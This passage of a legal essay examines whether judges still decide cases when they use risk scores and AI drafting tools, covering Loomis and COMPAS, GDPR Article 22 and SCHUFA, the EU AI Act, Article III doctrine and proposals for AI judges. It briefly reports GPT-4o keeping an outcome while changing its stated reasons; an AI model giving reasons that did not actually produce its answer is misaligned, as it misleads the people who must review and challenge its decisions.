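The law seldom requires a judge to keep a dated note of the intended outcome, though one would help show who decided the case. Courts and legislatures use other tests, and a judge can pass one and fail another on the same facts. Wisconsin's highest court looks for reasons that would support a sentence without an algorithmic score. The European Union's highest court has looked at how heavily people rely on a score in practice. In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada considered little more than whether issuing a ruling is something judges normally do.

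### What Wisconsin judges may do with COMPAS

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them when sentencing him. The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales.

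The same report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

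In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's three arguments that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process. Loomis objected that the formula was a trade secret, and the court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report and argue that the score was wrong. This is only a partial answer, because a defendant who confirms that the report counts his 12 arrests correctly still can't tell whether the formula gives them too much weight.

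Loomis also argued that COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence because it describes groups. The court agreed that the tool can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals. It also agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem, but saw no such problem if the score was one factor among several. Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court accepted that this makes the predictions more accurate and found no proof that Horne had relied on gender.

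The court then set limits. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the score be the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and should carry five warnings:

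- The company keeps the weights secret.
- The scores describe groups.
- Some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority defendants as high risk.
- Nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its designers made it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to reconcile with the uses the court allowed, such as diverting low-risk people from prison to an alternative. If two defendants differ only in their scores, and the judge diverts the one with the low score, the score has determined which of them goes to prison. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, similarly said that a high score will make a lenient sentence much less likely, regardless of the court's opinion.

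Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion. She wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The distinction makes sense, but it turns on how the judge reasoned, and an appeals court can assess that only from what the judge said.

### Naming other factors

After Loomis challenged the sentence, Horne said it would have been "exactly the same" without the COMPAS report. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. Horne may well have been right, since Loomis had repeatedly broken the terms of earlier supervision. But he said this only when a different answer could have led to a new sentencing, and nobody had recorded his view before he saw the score.

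A judge could easily satisfy the court's rule even when a score changes the sentence. In an invented case, a judge who would otherwise have imposed two years sees a high COMPAS score and imposes four. The law allows up to six years, and the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record could justify either sentence. The judge writes a page about the crime and the record, then adds that COMPAS supports the same conclusion. An appeals court would find independent support for the sentence, even though the judge doubled it because of the score.

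The rule therefore tests whether a sentence can be justified without the score, but not whether the score produced it. It still has some value because it excludes sentences that only the score could justify and gives the defendant stated reasons to challenge on appeal.

Justice Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This might make a judge think harder about the score, although a standard paragraph could satisfy the requirement too. The warnings may not add much either, since they did not change former jurors' bail decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment. Abrahamson also complained that her court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they refused a brief from the company that made it.

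AI drafting weakens the rule further because judges no longer have to think of the independent factors themselves, as they did in 2016. An AI assistant can now write a page of them for any sentence a judge asks it to justify.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the person explicitly consents to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

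Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires human involvement to be meaningful. This is meant to stop an organisation from arguing that a decision was not "solely" automated because a person approved whatever the software recommended. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole, in which one organisation calculates a score and another formally decides.

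The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

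The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, neither organisation would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it had not decided anything and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court therefore held that Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless one of the exceptions applies.

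Loomis faced much the same problem, since Horne could not explain the COMPAS formula and the company did not have to. The Wisconsin court accepted this as long as the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The European court did not exempt a secret score from Article 22 merely because another organisation made the final decision.

The European test also has a weakness. A finding that banks nearly always refuse people with low scores shows how often the banks' decisions match the scores, but the banks might have refused many of those people anyway. A court applying the SCHUFA test to a judicial tool would also need to know what judges decide without the tool. In the Dane County trial, judges would have made most of the decisions that agreed with the PSA without seeing it, so the PSA would probably fall well short of a determining role there.

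Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to courts' use of personal data in civil cases, although data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. The GDPR does not cover criminal cases, where the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to adopt a similar ban. National law may authorise exceptions if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The SCHUFA ruling concerned private lending, so extending it to a judge who relies heavily on a risk score would require further argument.

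### The EU's rules for court software

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool as well as the decision. It classifies AI as "high-risk" if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. High-risk tools are legal, but their makers and users have extra duties. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026 and has given examples of how it would classify court software.

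| What the tool does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts the reasoning and outcome of a ruling | Yes |
| Selects precedents to fit the facts and suggests how they apply | Yes |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible, subject to staff review | Yes |
| Searches case law by topic or keyword | No |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it has not addressed | No |
| Improves the style of a judge's draft | No |
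| Assigns cases by workload and specialism | No |

Timing explains some of these differences. Software that writes a ruling for the judge is high-risk, while software that compares the judge's own draft with the file is not, as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve the facts. This is close to a rule based on whether the judge had reached a conclusion before using the software.

Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines, a tool can be high-risk even if a human is involved in the decision. A court could not avoid the duties that apply to high-risk tools by pointing out that a judge signs every ruling. Under the GDPR, however, genuine human involvement does take a decision outside Article 22.

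The AI Act's most relevant duty here is human oversight. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires users, such as courts, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's introductory text adds that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision. These duties protect the judge's opportunity to decide but cannot guarantee that the judge reads the file.

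Courts don't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes court software. Tools already in service by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but makers and users of tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installs a drafting assistant in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years without meeting the oversight duty, provided the design doesn't change significantly.

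Some of the most influential tools would probably not fall under the Act. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its introductory text excludes software that only applies rules written by people. A sentencing grid like the American one would be hard to fit into that definition, even though it can change a sentence by years.

### The French and Chinese rules

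France restricts courts more tightly when they assess a person's behaviour. Under Article 47 of its 1978 data protection law, no court decision involving such an assessment may be based on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This rule does not contain the word "solely", whereas the same article bans other significant decisions, with exceptions, only when they rest solely on automated processing.

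A French judge who gave three reasons for refusing probation, one of them a COMPAS score, could therefore break the rule even if the other two were sufficient. Much would depend on whether a higher court thought the score was part of the basis for the decision or just something the judge had seen. The rule wouldn't prevent a judge from using software to estimate compensation for a broken leg or to draft a ruling on a contract, because neither task involves evaluating anyone's personality.

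China's Supreme People's Court issued *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 8 December 2022, with immediate effect for every court in the country and every kind of case. CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that AI may only assist judges and may not make decisions, and that judges remain personally accountable for their judgments. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* describes the document as guidance and says China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

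Chinese courts' use of AI could still pressure judges to conform. According to CGTN, the software can compare a judge's draft with earlier rulings in similar cases and warn the judge if they are inconsistent. The judge must then provide an additional explanation. The software is advisory in the sense used here, because the judge can keep the draft unchanged. But only judges who depart from the earlier rulings have extra work, and a judge who follows an unsuitable precedent gets no warning.

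### A ruling allegedly made entirely by AI

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer who represented himself in a Nevada divorce case, made the most extreme claim so far that a judge had delegated decisions to AI. Yona's *No Can Sue* explains that Judge Mari Parlade denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a heading that local rules required. Phillips replied that the heading was there, but not entirely in capital letters. He concluded that AI had searched for the capitalised phrase, failed to find it and decided the motions without Parlade checking the result.

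This was weak evidence, since a hurried clerk with a checklist could have made the same mistake. Phillips also had a long record of unsuccessful litigation. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted at least ten federal cases in which he had alleged misconduct connected with state courts.

Phillips sued Parlade in federal court, where he had to overcome judicial immunity, the rule that people generally cannot sue judges for damages over their rulings. Immunity does not cover nonjudicial acts or acts taken in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied because Parlade had handed the entire decision to AI "without any discretionary human thought".

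On 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, adopting part of a magistrate judge's recommendation. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, reports that the court considered whether the act was a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling was clearly a normal judicial function, the ruling concerned Phillips's own case, and nobody alleged that the events had happened outside chambers. Phillips also cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

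The court did not find that Parlade had used AI. It held that the lawsuit failed even if Phillips's account was true, and Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports Phillips's allegation.

The court also did not decide whether a ruling made wholly by AI would be valid. Immunity depends on the type of act, not on how well the judge performed it. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court gave immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing and without appointing anyone to represent her. That approval was also a judicial act, though few people would defend how the judge reached it.

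Someone who suspects that AI decided their case can still appeal, under a different standard. For example, Wisconsin's appeals courts can overturn a sentence imposed "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process". A judge could therefore be immune from a lawsuit over a ruling that a higher court sets aside because the judge did not really make it.

### Four conditions

None of these rules provides a complete test, but together they suggest four conditions that a judge should meet to count as the decision-maker.

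The judge must have the power to decide against the tool's recommendation, so the recommendation cannot be binding. The judge also needs enough time to consider the case and a real alternative to choose. A Virginia judge who wants to send someone to a drug treatment programme with no free places does not fully have that power, even if the guidelines are advisory.

The judge must also be able to read the evidence and the parties' arguments in the record, and to know which facts the tool took into account. A summary or a draft is not enough, because the judge cannot tell from either what was left out. In Loomis's case, Horne had the file but not the COMPAS formula, so he met this condition only in part.

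The third condition is that the judge makes their own assessment, meaning that different evidence could have led to a different decision even if the recommendation had been the same. In the case of Reed, the invented car thief, a judge who would impose the same terms with or without the hospital's letter, just because the table recommends them, has not made an assessment. A judge can still meet this condition while following a tool, for example by reading the file, finding the arguments evenly balanced and letting the score break the tie.

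Finally, the judge must be answerable, by giving reasons that the parties can read and a higher court can review. Without those reasons, the losing side has to guess what to challenge on appeal. There must also be a right of appeal, because bad reasons may otherwise have no consequence.

An independent assessment is the hardest of these to verify. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a government minister about how he had reached a decision, and compared it to questioning a judge. Litigants therefore usually have to infer from the written reasons, which someone else may have drafted, whether a judge thought about the case.

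American courts faced this problem long before AI, because busy trial judges sometimes sign findings written by the winning side's lawyers. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised the practice but held that such findings still count as the judge's own. The trial judge had announced the decision and the main reasons before asking for a fuller draft, and had let the other side respond to it. Those steps gave the Court some evidence that the judge had personally made the decision, which a signature alone would not have provided.

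### Three difficult judges

The table applies the conditions to three invented judges who receive advisory recommendations from AI. The last two columns describe the same judge, who sees only the cases the software flags.

| Condition | Signs without reading | Reads everything, always agrees | Flagged cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to decide otherwise | Yes | Yes | Yes | On paper |
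| Access to the record | Yes, but unused | Yes | Yes | On paper |
| Own assessment | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Answerability | In part | Yes | Yes | In part |

A judge who signs rulings without reading them has the legal power to decide but does not use it. Under the reasoning in *Phillips*, that judge would still be immune. The rulings might also pass the *Loomis* test, because an appeals court would see that they listed plenty of independent factors and might not learn that the software had chosen them. European law should treat the signature as a token gesture, if anyone could prove what had happened. Court software could supply some of that proof by recording when a judge opens each file. If a judge signed 40 rulings in 20 minutes, an average of 30 seconds each, the timing would be strong evidence that the judge had not read them, without any need to ask what the judge was thinking.

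Parties can appeal this judge's rulings, and a higher court can correct a wrong result. But the judge never considered the reasons for the rulings and cannot honestly defend them, so the judge is only partly answerable.

The judge who reads everything and always agrees is harder to classify. Constant agreement over a few cases means very little. Suppose that one recommendation in 20 contains an error that a careful reader of the file would catch. The chance of ten sound recommendations in a row is then about 60% (0.95¹⁰), so a careful judge would often have no reason to disagree. The chance of 100 in a row is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰), so a judge who has agreed 100 times has almost certainly missed an error, unless the tool is much more accurate than that. If only one recommendation in 100 contains such an error, the chance of 100 sound recommendations in a row rises to about 37%.

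The SCHUFA test could give the wrong answer here, because the outcome would match the recommendation in every case even if the judge had examined each one thoroughly. Giving the judge practice files with planted errors would better test whether the judge's reading affects the decision.

A judge who sees only flagged cases is the decision-maker only in those cases. Suppose software handles 200 small claims, sends 30 to the judge and issues the other 170 rulings in the judge's name. The judge may be free to open any of the 170 files but has no particular reason to choose one. Whoever set the rule for flagging cases has had more influence over those rulings than the judge. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the 170 rulings would probably count as solely automated decisions, so they would need an exception, such as authorisation by a law with suitable safeguards.

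A right to ask for human review helps only the people who use it. If ten of the 170 rulings are wrong and one in five of the people affected asks for a review, the judge can correct two of them, and the other eight stand. The judge could also check a random sample, which would be a sensible way to supervise the software but would not mean the judge had decided the remaining cases. If the judge read 20 of the 170 rulings and found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about one in seven.

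## What lifetime appointment changes

Judges have little real power to reject an algorithm's recommendation if they can be punished for doing so. Lifetime appointment rules out the most obvious punishments, losing the job or losing pay. But it also leaves few ways to deal with a judge who approves every recommendation without reading the file.

### Good behaviour and protected pay

Under Article III of the US Constitution, federal judges "hold their Offices during good Behaviour", and nobody may cut their pay while they serve. A judge stays in office until death, resignation or retirement unless the House of Representatives impeaches the judge and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict. Congress has rarely removed a judge, and never merely for unpopular rulings.

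The founders adopted lifetime appointment in response to the king's control over how long colonial judges served and what they earned, a complaint in the Declaration of Independence that the U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *Stern v. Marshall* (2011). In *Federalist 78* (1788), one of the essays written to support the Constitution, Alexander Hamilton defended the new rule by arguing that tenure protects judges from the ruler in a monarchy and from an overreaching legislature in a republic. He described the courts as so weak that the other branches could easily intimidate them, and he thought nothing would do more for judges' independence than permanent office.

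Hamilton was worried about people who could put pressure on a judge. A risk score can't do that, so tenure matters mainly when someone with power over a judge wants the score followed. For example, a state legislature that had paid for a risk tool might refuse to reappoint a judge who kept overriding it. Virginia's legislature could do this because it chooses the state's judges. A federal judge appointed for life doesn't face that risk.

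Most American states elect some or all of their judges, or make them win a public vote to stay in office. Some federal judges also serve fixed terms. The Federal Judicial Center's *Defining the Boundaries Between Article III and Non-Article III Courts* (2026) lists terms of 15 years for Tax Court judges, 14 for bankruptcy judges and eight for full-time magistrate judges, who assist the federal trial courts. In many other countries, judges serve until a retirement age, such as 70 on Australia's High Court and 75 on Canada's Supreme Court. This gives them almost the same protection as a lifetime appointment, because nobody decides whether they deserve another term.

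Whether an appointment is renewable probably matters more than its length. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve a single term of up to 12 years, so they have no reason to please whoever makes the appointments. American bankruptcy judges serve longer terms but may have such a reason if they want to be reappointed.

### The argument that no tool can bind a federal judge

Article III supports an argument that Congress cannot make a tool binding in federal court:

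1. Only judges with tenure and protected pay may exercise the judicial power of the United States.
2. Deciding a contested case is an exercise of that power.
3. A recommendation that the judge has to follow decides the case.
4. A binding recommendation therefore takes away power that the Constitution reserves for the judge.

The first premise has many exceptions. Congress can send some disputes, especially those between a person and the government, to officials without tenure. The Federal Judicial Center counted nearly 2,000 administrative law judges in 2017. These judges work inside government agencies and handle matters such as Social Security claims. Article III doesn't govern state courts, so it would not stop New Jersey from making the PSA binding in Reed's case. The first premise is much more likely to hold in a federal prosecution like Marsh's, or in a lawsuit between private parties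 in federal court. In those cases the second premise is hard to dispute.

The third premise is the weak one because of *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). John Mistretta pleaded guilty in a cocaine case and received 18 months under the sentencing guidelines, which were still binding. According to the Federal Judicial Center's summary, his lawyers argued that the Sentencing Commission interfered with a fundamental part of a judge's role. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by eight votes to one. It accepted that the guidelines "bind judges and courts" and noted that Congress had considered and rejected making them advisory. But the Commission wrote general rules rather than deciding cases, and individual judges still passed sentence. The Court added that Congress can fix the punishment for a federal crime itself, and that no branch of government had ever had exclusive control over sentencing.

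*Mistretta* only partly defeats the third premise. Even the binding guidelines let a judge depart from the range in unusual cases. Much of Mistretta's challenge also concerned the Commission itself, including its membership and the president's power to remove its members. Mandatory minimums usually allow no such departures, but Congress writes those itself. The Court has never upheld a system in which somebody other than Congress writes sentencing rules that allow no exceptions.

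*Booker* doesn't support the premise. The Court objected to the binding range because judges were finding facts that a jury should have found. If a jury found those facts, or the defendant admitted them, the objection would no longer apply and the range would bind the judge just as tightly.

### A rule made in advance or a ruling in one case

The argument works better against some binding tools than others. Suppose Congress passed a law requiring exactly 64 months for any bank robber at level 24 and category II. The judge would still have to decide whether Marsh brandished the pistol and whether his earlier jail term counts. Suppose instead that the law required the judge to impose whatever sentence a software tool reports, and the tool determines from Marsh's file that he brandished the pistol and reports 64 months. Marsh gets the same sentence, but the second law takes the whole decision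 away from the judge. *Mistretta* supports the first law much better than the second, because the Supreme Court described rules as general standards "divorced from the individual fact situation" on which judges normally act.

AI can blur this distinction because developers finalise a model before anyone uses it, much as legislators settle the words of a statute. A binding version of the PSA would still resemble a rule. Anybody can add up the points, and Reed's lawyer could argue that a hearing Reed missed while in hospital should not count. A large language model that processes a whole file is closer to a judge making a ruling, because nobody can predict its result for Marsh until it has been run on his file. An article summarised by The Living Library predicts that AI will push courts away from case-by-case moral judgement and towards standardised "codified justice". If so, *Mistretta* would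 allow binding rules on more of what judges now decide.

Kieffaber (2025), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a system that removes the distinction. A new country adopts Judge.AI, a model that decides every case and also tells anyone who asks whether a planned action would be legal. The answer always matches the later ruling, so the model works like an enormous, perfectly predictable statute. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the meaning of a law's words rather than guess at the legislators' intentions, have to welcome this system because predictability is their real aim.

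But Judge.AI applies the law to facts that somebody submits. Someone planning to open a bar can describe it accurately beforehand, but Marsh and the bank teller may disagree about whether he pointed the gun at her, and no earlier query can settle that. Whoever decides which account to submit keeps a large part of a judge's power.

A workable test for Article III might therefore be whether the judge finds the facts. If the judge does, and a published formula converts them into a sentence, the tool acts as a rule, and *Mistretta* suggests that Congress may make it binding. A tool that finds the facts itself and determines the result is much harder to defend.

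The Constitution also limits the reverse arrangement, in which the judge rules first and somebody else can change the result. In *Gordon v. United States* (1865), the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from the Court of Claims because the treasury secretary could revise that court's judgments. If a judge's sentences took effect only after a government department's software approved them, the judge's role would be advisory in much the same way.

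### Magistrate judges as a precedent

Magistrate judges are the closest parallel in federal court to an advisory tool. District judges, the trial judges appointed for life, choose magistrate judges and can ask them to hold a hearing and recommend a ruling.

In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the defendant asked the court to exclude statements he had made to federal agents about a gun. He testified that the agents had promised to get the charges dropped, and the agents denied it. A magistrate heard the witnesses, believed the agents and recommended admitting the statements. The district judge read the transcript, listened to the lawyers' arguments and accepted the recommendation without hearing the witnesses.

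The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. The statute required the judge to make a fresh "determination" of any point a party disputed, but not to hold a fresh hearing. The Court held that this satisfied Article III "so long as the ultimate decision is made by the district court". Justice Blackmun added that even if somebody put pressure on a magistrate, a judge with life tenure was "waiting in the wings" and could correct any errors.

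The ruling also made it easier for a judge to agree with a magistrate than to disagree. In a footnote, the majority warned of "serious questions" if a judge rejected a magistrate's view of which witness to believe without hearing the witness in person. The judge could therefore accept the recommendation from the transcript but would probably need another hearing to reject it, which gives a busy judge a reason to accept it.

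The dissenters thought the judge had not really decided the dispute. Justice Stewart argued that nobody could decide afresh whom to believe without watching the witnesses. Justice Powell would have required a new hearing only when the outcome depended entirely on credibility, as it did for Raddatz. Powell's position seems the most sensible, since a judge can check most documents in a file but cannot see a witness's hesitation in a transcript.

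*Stern* involved a judge without tenure who did more than recommend a decision. Pierce Marshall brought a defamation claim in the bankruptcy of his father's widow, Vickie Lynn Marshall, the model known as Anna Nicole Smith. She counterclaimed that he had prevented his father from making her a large gift, and the bankruptcy judge awarded her more than $400 million. The Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that a bankruptcy judge could not give final judgment on her counterclaim. The majority wrote that a court with such broad powers was "no mere adjunct of anyone", since its judgment would have taken effect even if nobody appealed, and on appeal a district judge would have had to defer to its findings of fact.

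| | Magistrate in *Raddatz* | Bankruptcy judge in *Stern* | AI assistant drafting a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces | A recommendation | A final judgment | A recommendation |
| Hears witnesses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tenured judge's task | Decide disputed points afresh | Hear any appeal, with deference on facts | Depends on court rules |
| Chosen by | District judges | Appeals courts | The judge or court administrators |

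*Stern* would be a serious obstacle to a federal system in which software decided private lawsuits and tenured judges heard only the appeals. Consent might make a difference, since magistrate judges can already hold civil trials if all parties agree.

### Does the reasoning extend to software?

Read literally, *Raddatz* allows advisory software, because the judge still makes the ultimate decision. But the majority also relied on the district court's control over the magistrate, and Blackmun noted that district judges appoint magistrates and can remove them. A court can cancel a software contract, but the developer decides how the model works and may change it without asking any judge. The magistrate had also seen and heard the witnesses, which gave the judge a reason to respect the recommendation. An AI assistant that has read the same transcript as the judge lacks that advantage.

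Congress passed a statute that let judges refer motions to magistrates. If a judge relies on software without such a statute, this raises the question of what judges may delegate on their own authority. *The Judicial Nondelegation Doctrine* (Iuliano, 2023) examines the rule that courts may not delegate judicial power, including tests based on "core judicial functions" and "ultimate authority". The choice of test could matter a great deal for AI drafts, because a judge who signs every draft unread keeps the ultimate authority, at least formally, but has given away a core function.

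Courts could usefully copy the magistrate system's rule that the parties receive the magistrate's report and can object to it, after which the judge must decide the disputed points afresh. If a court sent AI drafts to the parties with the same right to object, Marsh's lawyer could point out that the draft sentencing decision left out his children. This would help with missing facts, which a judge is unlikely to notice alone. It would help much less for people who have no lawyer to check the draft.

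### Machines as the founders' ideal judges

In *Mere Machines*, Showalter (2026) argues that the Constitution favours machine judges, at least in theory. Thomas Jefferson described judges in 1776 as "mere machines", and Showalter, an originalist, finds the same idea in Hamilton and in the English legal writers the founders read. They believed a judge finds and applies the law rather than choosing what it should be. Software that consistently reached correct decisions and explained them well would therefore be their ideal judge. Showalter stresses that such software is hypothetical, so pointing out the mistakes of current AI does not rebut the argument.

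A better reply is that the argument works only if every case has a correct answer. Coan and Surden found that chatbots gave opposite answers to constitutional questions depending on the method of interpretation they were told to use. Showalter can answer that originalism supplies the method, but originalists disagree about many cases, and someone would have to settle those disagreements when building the machine.

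Originalists also have to account for the rest of Article III. The founders gave judges a salary and let them serve during good behaviour, which makes little sense for software. Showalter could reply that these protections were only meant to get accurate rulings from people who might be bribed or threatened. Kieffaber similarly argues that the separation of powers is a remedy for human failings and that an AI judge would not need it.

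This reply leaves out the people who control the software. Anyone who can retrain a model, rewrite its instructions or replace it has the kind of power over its rulings that the king had over colonial judges. If a president's staff could update the model the night before a case against the government, the model would be less independent than a judge whom the president cannot dismiss. Keeping an AI judge independent would mean protecting its developers and administrators from political pressure and preventing them from using their own positions to influence its rulings.

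Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, comes close to this solution. Volokh sees little reason to give AI judges life tenure, because they would not shape their rulings to keep a job or get a better one. Courts could replace them about every three years as the technology improves. To keep the law from changing sharply with each replacement, the people who choose the new model could serve staggered 18-year terms, so the humans who select the judge would hold the long, secure appointments. Volokh accepts that AI judges would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions.

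In Volokh's test, an AI and, say, ten ordinary human judges write opinions, and a panel rates how persuasive they are without knowing who wrote them. The AI passes if it matches the average judge. Volokh would promote AI gradually, from drafting opinions to deciding cases, once judges consistently found its drafts persuasive enough to adopt. The blind test is a reasonable way to compare written arguments, but judges' adoption of drafts is much weaker evidence. Judges might adopt nearly every draft because the drafts are excellent, or because the judges have stopped checking them. In the second case, a court that promoted the AI would remove the last person who might have caught the AI's errors.

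Other critics reject the test itself. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, challenges the idea that AI should judge people because it can sound like a judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, of Yale Law School, argues that even an AI that perfectly predicted a good judge's rulings could not make valid ones, because its output would come from patterns in legal texts and not from the reasons that a legal decision needs. Volokh answers that only the output matters. That is less persuasive for a ruling than for a translation, which readers can use without caring how it was produced, because the losing side is entitled to the reasons that actually decided the case. The concern is not just theoretical, since GPT-4o kept its result and changed its reasons when Posner and Saran gave it a different judicial philosophy. But human judges also conceal their reasons, as the ones who never mentioned sympathy in the same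 war crimes case seem to have done.

### Less to fear, and less to answer for

Albright attributed part of the effect of Kentucky's lenient recommendations to the protection from blame they gave judges, who face elections there. Lifetime appointment should weaken this effect. In the earlier invented example, a recommendation of release lowered the weight that an elected judge gave to a later violent crime from four to three, which raised the threshold for detention from 20% to 25%. A judge appointed for life, who faces no election, might start at three and fall only to 2.8. The threshold would then rise from 25% to about 26%, so the same recommendation would change far fewer decisions.

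Tenured judges still care somewhat about blame. A trial judge may hope for a seat on an appeals court, and a notorious release could ruin that chance. In *Mistretta*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that presidents can promote judges, but did not think this corrupted them. That may be true of judges in general, but an ambitious judge might still prefer to have a risk score on the record. Tenure also doesn't protect judges from criticism by newspapers, colleagues and victims' families.

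Lifetime appointment also protects judges who use tools badly. A judge who approves every recommendation unread is unlikely to face impeachment, and judicial immunity generally prevents people from suing the judge over the rulings. Judicial councils, the groups of judges who handle discipline in the federal courts, can censure a colleague or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. In 2023 the council of one appeals court stopped assigning new cases to Pauline Newman, a 96-year-old judge who had refused medical tests, but she kept her office and salary. Councils generally dismiss complaints that a ruling was wrong, so a litigant would need evidence of how the judge worked.

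A judge who ignores every recommendation is about as safe as one who follows them all. Appeals courts can reverse a sentence if the judge fails to consider the guideline range, but judges don't have to follow a risk score that the law only allows them to consult. Appeals put more pressure on judges who sentence outside the range than on those who stay within it, and life tenure doesn't change that.

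Publicity can influence tenured judges, but its effect depends on what the public can see. Since 1990, a federal law has required regular public reports naming judges who have left motions undecided for more than six months. No such report shows whether judges read the files. A judge close to the deadline therefore has a good reason to accept an AI draft and, apart from conscience and the risk of reversal, little reason to spend an afternoon checking it.

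According to the Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI*, the Senate Judiciary Committee responded to the orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew by saying that the Senate confirms federal judges, "not computer software", and its chairman called on every judge to prevent misuse of AI. Both judges tightened their rules, so criticism can work without any threat to a judge's job. But the criticism began with mistakes that the losing side's lawyers could easily prove, and the Senate would probably never have heard about a draft that left out Marsh's children.

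### Which judges the field studies cover

Almost none of the field research on tools concerns judges with lifetime appointments.

| Tool and place | Who decided | How they hold office |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, Dane County | Court commissioners | Appointed, and work under elected judges |
| PSA, Utah | State judges | Appointed, then face regular public votes |
| Risk assessment, Kentucky | State judges | Elected for four or eight years |
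| Risk scores, Virginia | State judges | Chosen by the legislature for eight years |
| Sentencing risk tool, Pennsylvania | State judges | Elected for ten years, then face public votes |
| Sentencing worksheets, Alabama | State judges | Elected for six years |
| JudgeGPT, Pakistan | District judges | Career judges with a retirement age |
| Federal sentencing guidelines | District judges | Lifetime appointment |

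The federal sentencing guidelines are therefore the best evidence of how life-tenured judges treat advice. These judges had the most freedom to ignore the guideline range once it stopped binding them, yet about 60% of sentences outside immigration cases still fell within it just after *Booker*. That share has since dropped to about 40%. Judges with life tenure thus take advice into account, though not all of them defer to it. Yang found that newer judges followed the range less closely than longer-serving colleagues. Tenure cannot explain this difference, because both groups had it.

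The 60% figure may not hold for risk scores, because the appeal rules that favour the guideline range do not cover tools like COMPAS.

Some of the state results should apply to tenured judges more than others. The "political shield" that Stevenson and Doleac suspected in Virginia depends on judges fearing for their jobs, so it should be weaker in federal court. Anchoring probably still applies, since job security has no obvious effect on how a number influences a later estimate. The effect of haste probably does too, since a lifetime appointment would not have given Dane County's commissioners more time for their short hearings.

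The difference in tenure between state and federal judges matters less for bail, because magistrate judges, who serve renewable terms, usually make the first decision about release in federal cases. A district judge with life tenure can review the decision, but by then the defendant may have spent several days in jail.

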